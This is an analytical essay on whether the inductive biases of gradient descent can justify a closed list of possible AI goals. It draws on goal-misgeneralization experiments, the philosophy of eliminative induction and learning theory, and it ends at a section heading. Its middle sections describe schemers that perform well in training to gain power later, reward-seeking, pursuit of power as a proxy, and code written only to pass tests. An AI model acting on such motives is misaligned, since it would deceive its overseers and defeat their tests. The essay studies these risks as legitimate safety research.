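# Can the inductive biases of gradient descent justify a closed list of possible AI goals?

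## Why training can leave an AI system's goal undecided

To train a neural network, engineers choose its layout, the data or tasks, and a measure of success. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the network until it scores well. Nobody writes down what the finished system will pursue, so finding that out takes a separate investigation. One approach is to list the goals the system could have, rule out all but one, and conclude that it has the one left over. This works only if the list is closed, meaning that its user may treat it as exhaustive. A few small video-game experiments show that training data cannot supply such a list. That leaves the training procedure itself, with its built-in biases, as a possible source.

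### Weights, loss, gradient descent and reward

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label or a move in a game. The network's weights are the numbers that determine what those operations do. A straight line, y = Ax + B, is a very small model with two such numbers, A and B. The maze-solving network that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* has 3.5 million, and large language models have billions.

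The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a line drawn through points on a graph, it might be the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the points. Gradient descent starts from random weights and calculates, for each one, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The full set of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇L. The procedure then changes all the weights slightly to lower the loss, from w to w − η∇L(w), where w is the full set of weights and η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times. Because the loss depends only on what the network does with the training data, two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on that data have the same loss, however much their outputs differ on other inputs.

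In reinforcement learning, the system, usually called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In the experiments below, the reward affects the agent only through these changes to its weights. The agent's input is a picture of the game, with no description of what the reward is for.

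### What "goal" means here

A trained system's goal is what its behaviour tends to bring about, including in situations unlike those of its training. Using the word this way doesn't imply that part of the network represents the goal, or that the system wants anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses it similarly, calling behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if an observer can view it as performing some task well there. The paper adds that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. For example, the behaviour of a chess program that has only played beginners may be consistent with both "win" and "win quickly", and telling the two apart requires a stronger opponent.

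Sometimes the situation that separates two goals comes up only after training has ended. If the system then keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what training rewarded, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization. For example, a robot that walks steadily over unfamiliar ground to the wrong building has misgeneralized its goal, whereas falling over on that ground would be a loss of capability.

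### The cheese and the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of this. They used Procgen, a set of simple games in which a program generates each level, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising moves. In one game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The original version puts the cheese on a random square. The researchers changed it so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

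In all of those mazes, "get the cheese" and "go to the top right corner" produce the same path and the same reward, so training could not favour either goal on the basis of reward. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the cheese is somewhere else. When the researchers moved the cheese to random squares, the mouse went past it and navigated competently to the top right corner.

They then weakened the link between cheese and corner by training more agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, using larger and larger regions. As the region grew, the mouse found the cheese more often in fully random mazes, but position still influenced where the agents went until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because by then the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the reward.

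Their other well-known experiment uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the coin was later placed at random, the agent mostly ran to the end of the level without it, though it missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

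"Run to the end" was also ambiguous. Moving right and moving to the wall are the same behavior as long as the wall is solid, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. But these agents also have a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The component that chooses actions and the critic had generalized differently from the same training.

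A small share of training examples that distinguish two goals does not always determine which one a system learns, though 2% was enough in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the cheese-in-the-corner game for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and varied the share of training mazes that distinguished the two goals. Under standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10%. In a similar game, where the rival target was a dish instead of a corner, 1% was enough.

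They also prove a theorem that explains why a near-tie can behave like a tie. If rewards are scaled so that no level is worth more than 1, and α is the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, then a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible score. If it tolerates a shortfall of ε, and α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the wrong goal everywhere. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on something other than the reward.

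### More than two candidates

The examples so far compared two goals at a time, chosen because they are easy to name, but many more fit the same training record. One is "get the cheese if it lies top right, and otherwise avoid it". An agent with this goal would have collected every reward that the cheese-seeking agent collected. We can construct more by choosing any 100 squares outside the corner and deciding separately for each whether the agent should fetch or avoid cheese there. This gives 2¹⁰⁰ goals, about 10³⁰, and the training mazes provide no way to distinguish any two of them.

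The mouse's goal could also combine the cheese and the corner. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth a and reaching the corner is worth b. While the cheese is in the corner, every pair of positive values leads to the same route. Once the two are apart, the ratio of a to b determines how far out of its way the mouse goes for the cheese. Since a and b can be any positive numbers, there are infinitely many such goals, although many of them would lead to identical behaviour on a finite grid.

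In practice, too, a network has learned something other than "reach the cheese" or "reach the corner". Mini and colleagues studied one of the networks from the original maze experiments. In its training, the cheese had always been within the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. They ran it in 5,239 new mazes, all with the cheese outside that block and with a fork where the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

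Three distances, measured between the cheese, the fork and the corner, were enough to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would go to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". This modest gain leaves much unexplained, but it is evidence against the idea that the network chose at random. Straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese made a difference even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the path. A mouse that only weighed effort against reward would ignore straight-line distance, since it cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings affect which ones it pursues.

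An investigator might start with a closed list of two possible goals, "always get the cheese" and "always go to the corner". If the mouse turns aside for the cheese in a single maze, the investigator can rule out the corner and conclude that the mouse will always get the cheese. That prediction fails in more than a quarter of these mazes because the list was too short, even though the observation was correct and the reasoning valid.

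A purely behavioural notion of a goal does not avoid the need for a list, as the formal definition in Langosco and colleagues' paper illustrates. It compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. One treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function R, and averages over the candidates:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over all R in the set of candidates,

where η(R) is the probability given to R in advance. The other treats the path as the output of a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without any aim. If the first explanation makes the path more probable, it counts as goal-directed, and each R receives a probability in proportion to p(τ | R) · η(R).

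The researchers tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with paths they had constructed. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that reliably led to the wrong square and 0.0674 for largely aimless ones. The candidate goals were "reach this square", for each accessible square, and "reach the target wherever it is". That list was complete because the researchers had made up both the world and the paths. For larger environments, they write, it is generally hard to define a useful prior over objectives, and a reward function left out of the sum gets zero probability whatever the agent does.

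### What broke the tie

The training data left the maze agents' goal open, but the trained agents still behaved in a definite way when the cheese moved. Their inductive bias settled which way. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method arrive at one solution when others fit the training data equally well. The machine learning paper *How to Shift Bias* gives a similarly broad definition, covering every factor apart from the input data that influences which concept the learner selects.

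AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, gives the example of someone who records how energetic they feel at various times over a few days, connects the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines to forecast the future. The forecast is reasonably accurate between the points, but after the last one it may fall forever, which a person's energy doesn't do. More points would not help, because the error comes from using straight lines.

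Any learner that goes beyond its data needs some way of choosing among the conclusions the data permit, and "bias" is a neutral term for this. The review *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces this argument in machine learning to work by Mitchell around 1980, and notes that it closely parallels older arguments by the philosophers David Hume and Nelson Goodman about inference from past cases to new ones.

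A neural network's inductive bias has several sources. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), a paper on bias in AI, lists the network's architecture, the optimization algorithm and the loss function, and says that some of their effects may not be well understood. Shah and colleagues add chance, for example in the random initial weights. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents trained from different random seeds behaved consistently, so chance cannot have been the main factor there.

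The CoinRun result suggests that the bias can be strong. Any number of bizarre rules agree with "get the coin" on all the training levels, including the 2% with a misplaced coin, but differ from it on new ones. The trained agents still largely went for the coin. The number of goals that fit the training record is therefore a poor guide to how probable each one is, which gives the idea of a short list some initial appeal.

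It is harder to tell which feature the bias favours. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem, which matched the original line's colour but not its shape, in 89% of 102 trials. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a much larger set of maze experiments with other shapes and colours, in which shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Both teams used convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and neither team's training reward favoured colour or shape.

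*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which lists possible AI goals, grants that the vast majority of possible goals fall under "other" but suggests that inductive biases may point to the more salient entries. A closed list needs a firmer claim than this. If researchers understood these biases well enough, could they show that only a few goals were ever possible?

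## What a closed list of goals requires, and how existing lists fall short

Philosophers of science call the method of ruling out rival hypotheses eliminative induction. Much of their debate about it concerns the premise that sets the list of candidates, because careful tests cannot make up for a missing one. Their best example of a successful elimination comes from early quantum physics, and it provides a standard for judging published lists of AI goals.

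### The premise that fixes the list

Norton (1994), in *Science and Certainty*, sets out the form of the argument. Some premises define the set of possibilities, others let the investigator eliminate some of them, and the conclusion is whatever remains. A detective in a mystery novel eliminates suspects this way. When the reasoning is deductive, a false conclusion means that at least one premise was false. In the maze example, the false premise was that the mouse's goal must be either the cheese or the corner.

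Demonstrative induction reaches the same result from a general premise instead of a list. In Norton's example, we can't deduce that all ravens are black just from observing a number of black ravens. But if we add the premise that raven biology requires all ravens to have the same colour, one black raven is enough. The premise is equivalent to a list: all ravens are black, or all are white, or all are green, and so on for every colour. Observing a black raven eliminates every entry except "all ravens are black".

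A general fact about a domain can therefore replace a list too long to write out. No investigator could check 10³⁰ possible goals for a mouse one at a time, but a fact about training might exclude nearly all of them at once.

Neither form of argument removes the risk of error, but Norton claims that relying on a factual premise lets people examine that risk. Someone who concludes that all ravens are black because many are black relies on a rule of inference whose reliability is very hard to assess, whereas someone who relies on a premise about raven biology can study ravens. *Induction and confirmation*, Norton's summary of his research, describes a broader theory in which facts, rather than universal schemas, license inductive inferences.

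The premise will usually need support from ordinary, fallible induction, and Norton calls the argument's assurance worthless if adopting the premise is very risky. He recommends weak premises, which leave a very large universe of possibilities for the evidence to narrow. By contrast, a premise that allows only a short list of AI goals, say three, rules out most possibilities before anyone has run a test, so it needs a great deal of evidence of its own.

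In *The Principles of Demonstrative Induction (II.)* (1930), the philosopher C. D. Broad found that a strong premise of this kind was false. It was one of several postulates that the logician W. E. Johnson had used to derive natural laws from a few observations. Suppose an effect has several causes, and all but one are held fixed. The postulate implies that if two values of the remaining cause produce different effects, then no two values of it produce the same effect.

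With this postulate, two observations can support a broad conclusion. The time a compass needle takes to swing depends on its moment of inertia, its magnetic moment and the strength of the magnetic field around it. If an experimenter changes only the field strength and finds two different times, the postulate implies that each field strength gives a different time, which is correct.

Broad nevertheless judged the postulate false, because Johnson had ignored laws that are periodic functions. If E = C₁ sin C₂ and C₁ stays fixed, the effect E varies with C₂ but returns to the same value whenever C₂ increases by 2π. Alternating currents obey laws of this kind. Johnson's postulate had excluded part of known physics, and an experimenter could have made both measurements perfectly without discovering the mistake.

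Some philosophers looked for a premise that would support induction in general. Broad (1920) argued in *The Relation Between Induction and Probability (Part II.)* that the laws of probability were not enough to justify strong belief in any law, and that induction seemed to need an additional proposition about nature. John Maynard Keynes proposed one in 1921, the principle of limited independent variety. On this principle, an object's properties come in connected groups, and the number of independent groups is finite. A generalisation about such objects can then start with a probability above zero, which favourable instances can raise.

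The principle is too weak to provide a list of AI goals. A finite universe could have 10³⁰ members, and knowing that it is finite does not identify them. A stronger postulate would not bring certainty either. Broad (1944), in *Hr. von Wright on the Logic of Induction (II.)*, accepted that observed instances cannot establish a genuine generalisation with certainty, even when combined with postulates about nature, and turned to whether they could make one highly probable.

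In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman argues that eliminating hypotheses can be progress even when more than one remains. His main example is gravitation. Physicists described a broad class of rivals to Einstein's theory using a common set of numerical parameters, then used measurements to narrow the permitted values. Ruling out large classes of possible AI goals could be useful in the same way, but it would not be enough to identify which goal a system has.

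### How physicists showed that quanta were necessary

A hot object gives off radiation at many frequencies. Around 1900, physicists were trying to explain how the energy is distributed over those frequencies for a "black" body, one that absorbs all radiation. Classical physics allowed each component of the radiation to have any energy in a continuous range. The standard classical calculation gave a distribution that disagreed with the measurements and made the total energy infinite. Max Planck found a formula that fitted the measurements, but his derivation depended on allowing only the energies 0, hν, 2hν, 3hν and so on, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant.

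Planck had shown that these energy steps were enough to explain the measurements, but physicists could still hope that a less drastic change to classical physics would also explain them and keep energy continuous. A conference in 1911 prompted the mathematician Henri Poincaré to investigate whether the discontinuities were necessary or merely convenient, according to the University of Pittsburgh course notes *HPS 2523 History of Quantum Mechanics Fall 2012* (2012). He published his answer in 1912. The physicist Paul Ehrenfest had reached a similar result in 1911.

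As Norton reconstructs them, both arguments infer the theory from the measurements. Their main general premise is that black body radiation consists of a very large number of parts that exchange energy and are in equilibrium, so the observed behaviour is the most probable behaviour of all the parts together. This premise neither requires nor excludes continuous energies. Together with Planck's formula, it implies exactly Planck's energy steps.

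Other formulas also fitted the data, so an argument that assumed Planck's formula might have been too narrow. Poincaré and, more thoroughly, Ehrenfest therefore assumed only that the total energy is finite. They could still deduce a discontinuity, but only at the zero energy level. As Ehrenfest added constraints that brought the formula closer to Planck's, the discontinuity he could deduce also came closer to Planck's. Norton's earlier paper, *The determination of theory by evidence* (1993), uses this deduction as its main example of evidence that can single out a hypothesis.

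Physicists had good reasons to believe the general premise. It was a weakened version of the statistical mechanics that Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs had developed, so its support did not depend on the question at issue. Physicists also knew that giving up the premise would lead to a conflict with the second law of thermodynamics. If radiation did not consist of many parts, its energy and pressure would not fluctuate slightly, as a gas's do. Einstein's 1909 analysis implied that such radiation would violate the second law when in contact with a gas.

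Another way out was to deny that the radiation was in equilibrium. The physicist James Jeans tried this, but could not find a classical theory that agreed with both the observed spectrum and the known behaviour of electric charges. He abandoned the attempt and became one of the main proponents of quantum theory.

Philosophers still disagree about the case. *Classical physics and early quantum theory* argues that classical mechanics is compatible with the black body evidence, and so that Poincaré and Ehrenfest had not eliminated it. Bonk (1997), in *Newtonian gravity, quantum discontinuity and the determination of theory by evidence*, argues that it is wrong to think such deductions support their conclusions inductively, for example by eliminating rivals.

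The argument may also have had less influence at the time than its logic deserved. *Paul Ehrenfest on the Necessity of Quanta (1911)* (2004), which draws on Ehrenfest's notebooks and letters, concludes that his contemporaries largely missed his essential points. Norton himself notes that quantum theory's success with specific heats at low temperatures was especially important to its acceptance. The case is therefore better evidence of what an argument by elimination can prove than of what changed physicists' minds.

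A comparable argument about AI goals would start from a fact about gradient descent that researchers had confirmed for other reasons. The fact would have to be weak enough to allow strange goals until evidence ruled them out, and hard to deny without contradicting something else researchers know about training.

### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

To accept quanta, physicists also had to give up an older assumption that Hamiltonian equations, a very broad class, were adequate for all fundamental physics. Norton points out that this assumption was general enough to survive the change to relativity, and that both Jeans and Poincaré identified it as the one that had to be abandoned. Before 1900, a physicist who eliminated rival theories within the Hamiltonian framework would have seemed to be reasoning safely.

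In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that choosing a theory by eliminating its rivals is reliable only when scientists have considered all the serious alternatives, and that in the past they often had not. Later scientists accepted theories that the earlier evidence supported just as well, but that nobody had thought of when that evidence was new.

Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that all parts of the body give off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On Stanford's account, Darwin never conceived of the idea that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

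*Science and Certainty*, published twelve years before Stanford's book, contains a partial answer. Norton argues that near certainty is always relative to a body of evidence, so scientists can properly draw a conclusion that turns out to be wrong, then revise it when new evidence arrives. This is less reassuring for AI goals, because the new evidence may be what a system does after its release.

Another reason to expect unconceived alternatives, specific to AI goals, is that people tend to list goals they have words for, whereas a network can respond to features that nobody thought to name. Someone listing goals in advance could easily have left out the straight-line distance that influenced Mini and colleagues' maze network.

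One response is to add a catch-all hypothesis, that the true goal is none of those listed, and give it a probability. Suppose an investigator gives 0.4 to the goal the developers intended, 0.3 and 0.2 to two rivals, and 0.1 to the catch-all. Tests then rule out both rivals. The test results are equally probable under the intended goal and the catch-all, so they do not favour either. To update, the investigator removes the rivals and divides each remaining probability by their total, 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

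| Goal | Before the tests | After the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 40% | 80% |
| Rival A | 30% | 0% |
| Rival B | 20% | 0% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 20% |

The catch-all doubles from 10% to 20%, although no test produced evidence for it in particular. The intended goal is four times as probable as the catch-all both before and after the tests, and more tests of the same kind would not change this ratio. To finish with 99% confidence in the intended goal, the investigator would have needed to start with no more than about 0.4% on the catch-all. A closed list sets the catch-all to zero, so the same tests would make the intended goal certain.

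The assumption that the tests do not bear on the catch-all may be wrong, because the catch-all covers many goals and some of them might have failed the tests. If half of its probability belonged to such goals, it would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Dividing by the total remaining probability of 0.45 would then give about 11%. But the investigator cannot calculate what share belongs to goals that would have failed without describing the goals in the catch-all, and by definition nobody has described them. Further tests also cannot rule out a goal that leads to the same behaviour as the intended one in every test.

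Earman suggests that when someone thinks of a new theory, its probability should come from the catch-all's share. Anyone who initially gives the catch-all too little probability will therefore have too little to give the next good theory.

The failure to find alternatives might justify a small catch-all. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015) that failing to find alternatives to a theory can count as evidence for it. In their model, scientists do not know how many alternatives exist. A long, unsuccessful search is more probable if there are few, and a theory with few alternatives is more likely to be true, so under these assumptions the unsuccessful search raises the theory's probability. But the search may also have failed because the alternatives were too hard to find, and the more plausible this is, the less the search supports the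 theory.

A search that finds nothing to add to a list is stronger evidence that the list is complete if the search would probably have found a missing goal. Suppose, for illustration, that a list has a 50% chance of being complete before the search. If a search of an incomplete list would find nothing only 20% of the time, then finding nothing raises the chance that the list is complete to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. If it would find nothing 80% of the time, the chance rises only to 56%.

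For AI goals, the argument fails at an earlier point because the search for alternatives finds many. There are at least 10³⁰ for the maze mouse alone. An investigator can dismiss these only by restricting the search to goals that training could plausibly produce, and that requires the knowledge of inductive bias that was supposed to justify the list.

### The AI Goals Forecast

Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* (April 2025) is a careful attempt to list the goals of one imaginary system, Agent-3, from a scenario about AI in 2027. Its developers train it to predict text and then use reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer tasks. It can do the work of a human research engineer ten times faster, and its company runs 200,000 copies of it.

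Three of the six entries concern what people wanted the system to do. Agent-3 might follow its written specification, follow its developers' intentions even where they conflict with the specification, or adopt a distorted version of either. Fourth, it might pursue reinforcement, meaning a high score on whatever training measured.

The fifth entry covers proxies, which are goals that were correlated with reward in training but not elsewhere. For instance, if Agent-3 had trained on thousands of computer games, it might have acquired the goal of making score counters go up. A score counter in its workplace chat program could then distract it from its work. The entry also includes knowledge, resources and power, which help with many tasks and which the system might come to pursue for their own sake.

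The sixth entry, "other goals", is a catch-all. Three human forecasters estimated how likely each entry was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals. More than one entry could feature prominently, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Entry | Daniel | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of these | 70% | 40% | 50% |
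| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including power and resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |

These are guesses, and Kokotajlo describes the forecasters as extremely uncertain. Still, a closed list of the first five entries would require "other goals" to have zero probability, and all three forecasters gave it at least 50%. Thomas thought it more likely than any of the named entries.

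Some of that probability belongs to goals that people have already thought of. Kokotajlo describes several possibilities under "other". For example, Agent-3 might absorb the motives of AI characters in science fiction, or arrive at its own moral views through philosophical reasoning. Listing these separately would shrink the catch-all, but we can't tell from the forecast by how much.

"Other" also includes goals that a system could acquire mainly because of inductive bias. Almost any goal might lead a capable system to perform well in training, because doing well would help it pursue that goal later. The system might then end up with whichever of these goals is simplest or most natural for the network. The inductive biases that might favour the named entries could therefore also favour an unlisted goal. Kokotajlo describes predicting which concepts a network will most easily learn as goals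 as "more an art than a science (if even that)".

The overlap between entries also makes it harder to rule goals out. If only one entry could be true, strong evidence for it would count against all the others. But in the forecast, evidence that Agent-3 cares about its specification leaves open whether it also seeks reward, so an investigator would have to rule out each rival separately. Some entries are also too broad to show what the system would do. "Proxies" covers both score counters and political power, so an investigator who had ruled out every other entry would still not know which to expect.

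The forum version of the list, *What goals will AIs have?*, names possible "champions" for several entries, often with a question mark, which gives an idea of where the entries came from. It lists the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike next to reinforcement, and Kokotajlo next to the distorted version of what people wanted. It also asks readers which important considerations are missing. This is a sensible way to collect hypotheses that experts take seriously, but it gives no reason to think the collection is complete.

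### The behavioral selection model

A list has a better claim to completeness if its entries follow from a general principle. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris start from the fact that training selects for behaviour. A system's choices are driven by "cognitive patterns", such as its motivations. A pattern leads to actions, and one possible consequence of those actions is that the pattern survives training and influences what the system does in deployment. The fittest patterns are those that do most to bring this about, and the model predicts that they are more likely to shape the finished system.

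Mallen and Shlegeris derive three classes of motivation with maximal fitness. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or something close to it in the causal chain leading to influence in deployment, for its own sake. Schemers have some other long-term goal and perform well in training to gain the power to achieve it. Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as flattering the user or writing code that only passes the tests, that happen to fit the training tasks. If there is a single best way to behave in training, all three classes lead to it, and their behavior differs only after training.

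This is closer to what Poincaré and Ehrenfest did, because selection by training is a real, well-understood process that restricts the candidates. But it restricts only their behaviour in training, and many motivations can produce the same behaviour. A schemer's long-term goal can be almost anything, so an investigator who has ruled out the other two classes knows a good deal about how the system will behave while its developers test it, but little about what it will do with power. The kludges are also open-ended, because many combinations of narrow motives can score well.

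The three classes do not cover every motivation with maximal fitness, and Mallen and Shlegeris mention others in a footnote. Motivations with lower fitness can also survive if training stops before it reaches the best possible behaviour. In the model, the choice among all of these depends on "implicit priors", meaning whatever makes some motivations more probable than others before selection on behaviour, including inductive bias. The model therefore leaves open the question that a closed list would have to answer.

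The model also has a more basic limitation, which one of its two creators described in a clarification in May 2026. It leaves out how a system's own reflection and deliberation affect its motivations, and he thinks this might be their dominant cause. He also expects motivations to change during deployment, particularly if AI systems gain better memory, communicate better with one another and keep learning. He compares this to human culture, which accounts for much of what people want today but which selection in the ancestral environment does not explain. A list that is complete when training ends could therefore become incomplete later, even if the model is right about training.

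### The argument in four premises

Neither list, then, has a premise that makes it closed. For gradient descent to provide one, all four of the following would have to be true:

1. Training has a known inductive bias.
2. The bias excludes goals and does not merely disfavour them.
3. What remains, described as goals, is the short list.
4. This holds through every stage of training and in deployment.

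If all four are true, an investigator can set the catch-all to zero and rule out goals until one is left.

To count the bias as knowledge in premise 1, researchers must be able to establish it without already knowing the system's goal. If they infer from a network's move to the corner that it favours corners, using that bias to explain the move only redescribes the behaviour. The premise of Poincaré and Ehrenfest was stronger because its main support came from outside the black body problem.

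Premise 2 is necessary because a goal that training merely disfavours keeps some probability, and the catch-all calculation shows how that probability can grow as rival goals are ruled out. A weaker claim, approximate closure, would allow the missing goals some probability but put a stated limit on their total. That limit would have to be low, because in the example above, where the catch-all began at 10%, even perfect tests of both rivals left a 20% chance that the system had an unlisted goal.

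A bias could satisfy premise 2 without producing a list of goals. Gradient descent adjusts weights, whereas "get the cheese" is how people describe the resulting behaviour. Premise 3 requires the few solutions that training does not rule out to match the few goals that people have named.

Premise 4 extends the claim over time. Developers train a system like Agent-3 first on text and then with reinforcement learning, and a later stage could add goals that an earlier one had excluded or remove goals that it had favoured. Kokotajlo leaves open whether reinforcement learning would remove the motives that a system had absorbed from fiction about AI. Once deployed, the system also meets situations that were absent from its training, and reflection, memory and further learning may change its goals.

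## What a network can represent, what training can reach, and what training favours

Premise 2 requires the bias of training to exclude goals, not just make them less probable. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) takes two machine learning terms for this distinction from a 1997 textbook by Mitchell. A restriction bias limits which solutions a learning method can return, while a preference bias ranks or weights the solutions but leaves all of them possible.

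Someone who fits a line, y = Ax + B, to points on a graph has a restriction bias, because no choice of A and B gives a curve, even when the points follow one. Someone who allows any polynomial, but picks the one with the smallest coefficients among those that pass through every point, has a preference bias, and their polynomial will follow a curve if the points do.

Only a restriction bias can close a list of goals. To find out whether gradient descent has one, we can separate three sets of goals, each inside the one before. A goal is representable if some setting of the network's weights produces it. It is reachable if a given training procedure, with its usual starting weights, data and number of steps, can produce it. It is likely if training produces it in more than a stated share of runs, such as one in a hundred. A closed list can leave out a goal that is unrepresentable or unreachable,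 but not one that is merely unlikely.

Most of the relevant theorems are about functions, which assign an output to every input. A goal leads to a function because it determines what the system does in each situation. Premise 3 is about whether a short list of functions would amount to a short list of goals.

### Representation excludes very little

According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function to within any margin of error across a bounded range of inputs, although it may need an enormous number of units. A similar result holds for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) cites a 2020 proof by Yun and colleagues that sufficiently large transformers can approximate arbitrary functions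 from one sequence to another.

Abbe and Sandon (2020) point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if a computer can work out the answer to a yes-or-no question in T steps, a network whose size is roughly proportional to T² can represent the same function. A fairly small network can therefore represent a rule that is easy to program, such as "get the cheese if it lies top right, and otherwise avoid it".

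A network of fixed size does have limits on what it can represent. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that answer yes or no about a string of N zeros and ones, with at least a fixed margin of confidence. There are 2^(2^N) possible functions of this kind. In one version of the architecture, the number that a given transformer can represent has an upper bound that does not depend on N, and when the strings are long enough, it can represent only "always yes" and "always no".

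This is a restriction bias, but it doesn't help us draw up a list of goals. It excludes "is the first digit a 1?" just as firmly as it excludes bizarre functions, and it takes full effect only at lengths where the transformer can no longer do anything useful.

### Training can fit labels that mean nothing

In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe in detail, Zhang and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can reach only a small, well-behaved part of what a network can represent. They took a standard set of labelled images and replaced the labels with random ones. That left no pattern to learn, so a network could succeed only by memorising which label went with which image. Popular types of network memorised the labels almost perfectly.

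The same networks made few errors on the training images with either the original labels or random ones. On new images, they made few errors after training on the original labels and, unavoidably, many after training on random ones. If gradient descent could reach only a small set of functions, very few random labellings would have matched one of them, and the errors on the training images would have stayed high.

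Zhang and colleagues switched on and off three of the techniques engineers use to keep a network simple. Even with one or more of them on, the networks in most cases still fitted the random labels extremely well. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that in settings like this there is apparently little or no restriction bias.

The experiment shows that training can reach a huge range of functions when the data are changed to fit them, but not that it reaches many different functions from one ordinary data set. A mouse that has seen cheese only in the corner might still end up with one of a small number of goals.

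The result suggests a way to construct weights for a strange goal. An experimenter could add mazes with the cheese elsewhere, attach an arbitrary instruction to each ("fetch" or "avoid"), and train until the network fits both the old mazes and the new ones. If the network can memorise the instructions as easily as Zhang's networks memorised labels, it will collect full reward in the original mazes and follow the arbitrary instructions in the others. This would not show that training on the original mazes alone would ever find those weights.

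### How much stochastic gradient descent can learn

Engineers usually calculate the gradient for each step from a small random batch of the training data, a method known as stochastic gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon prove that this method can, in principle, learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn.

An algorithm is "efficient" here if the number of steps and examples it needs is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in some class from examples, then there is a network of polynomial size, with particular starting weights, that reaches practically the same accuracy when stochastic gradient descent trains it on one example at a time for a polynomial number of steps. The starting weights do not depend on which function in the class is the right one.

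The proof uses the starting weights to turn the network into a kind of computer. Each example triggers an update that changes the weights as the other algorithm would have changed its memory, so stochastic gradient descent runs that algorithm step by step.

Nobody trains networks like this, and random starting weights would not produce such a machine. Abbe and Sandon accept that there may be no practical reason to do it. But their theorem means that to prove deep learning cannot learn something efficiently learnable, one would have to assume more than the use of stochastic gradient descent. Likewise, anyone who claims that training never produces a certain goal has to specify the architecture, starting weights, data and computing budget the claim applies to.

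Batch size also matters. The value of a parity function depends on whether certain digits in a string of zeros and ones include an odd or even number of ones. Abbe and Sandon consider gradient descent that averages over all possible examples at every step, with a tiny amount of random noise in each update. They show that, for large enough n, no polynomial-size network trained this way can learn an unknown parity function on n-digit strings in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its starting weights. When n is 500, that is more than 10¹⁵ steps.

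Averaging the gradient over many examples causes the failure. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings, so a network that computes nearly the right parity is no more accurate than one that guesses. The contributions of different examples to the gradient almost cancel out, and what is left is smaller than the noise. A single example keeps the detail that averaging loses, so the specially built network can learn parities from one example at a time.

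### Parity: representable but hard to reach

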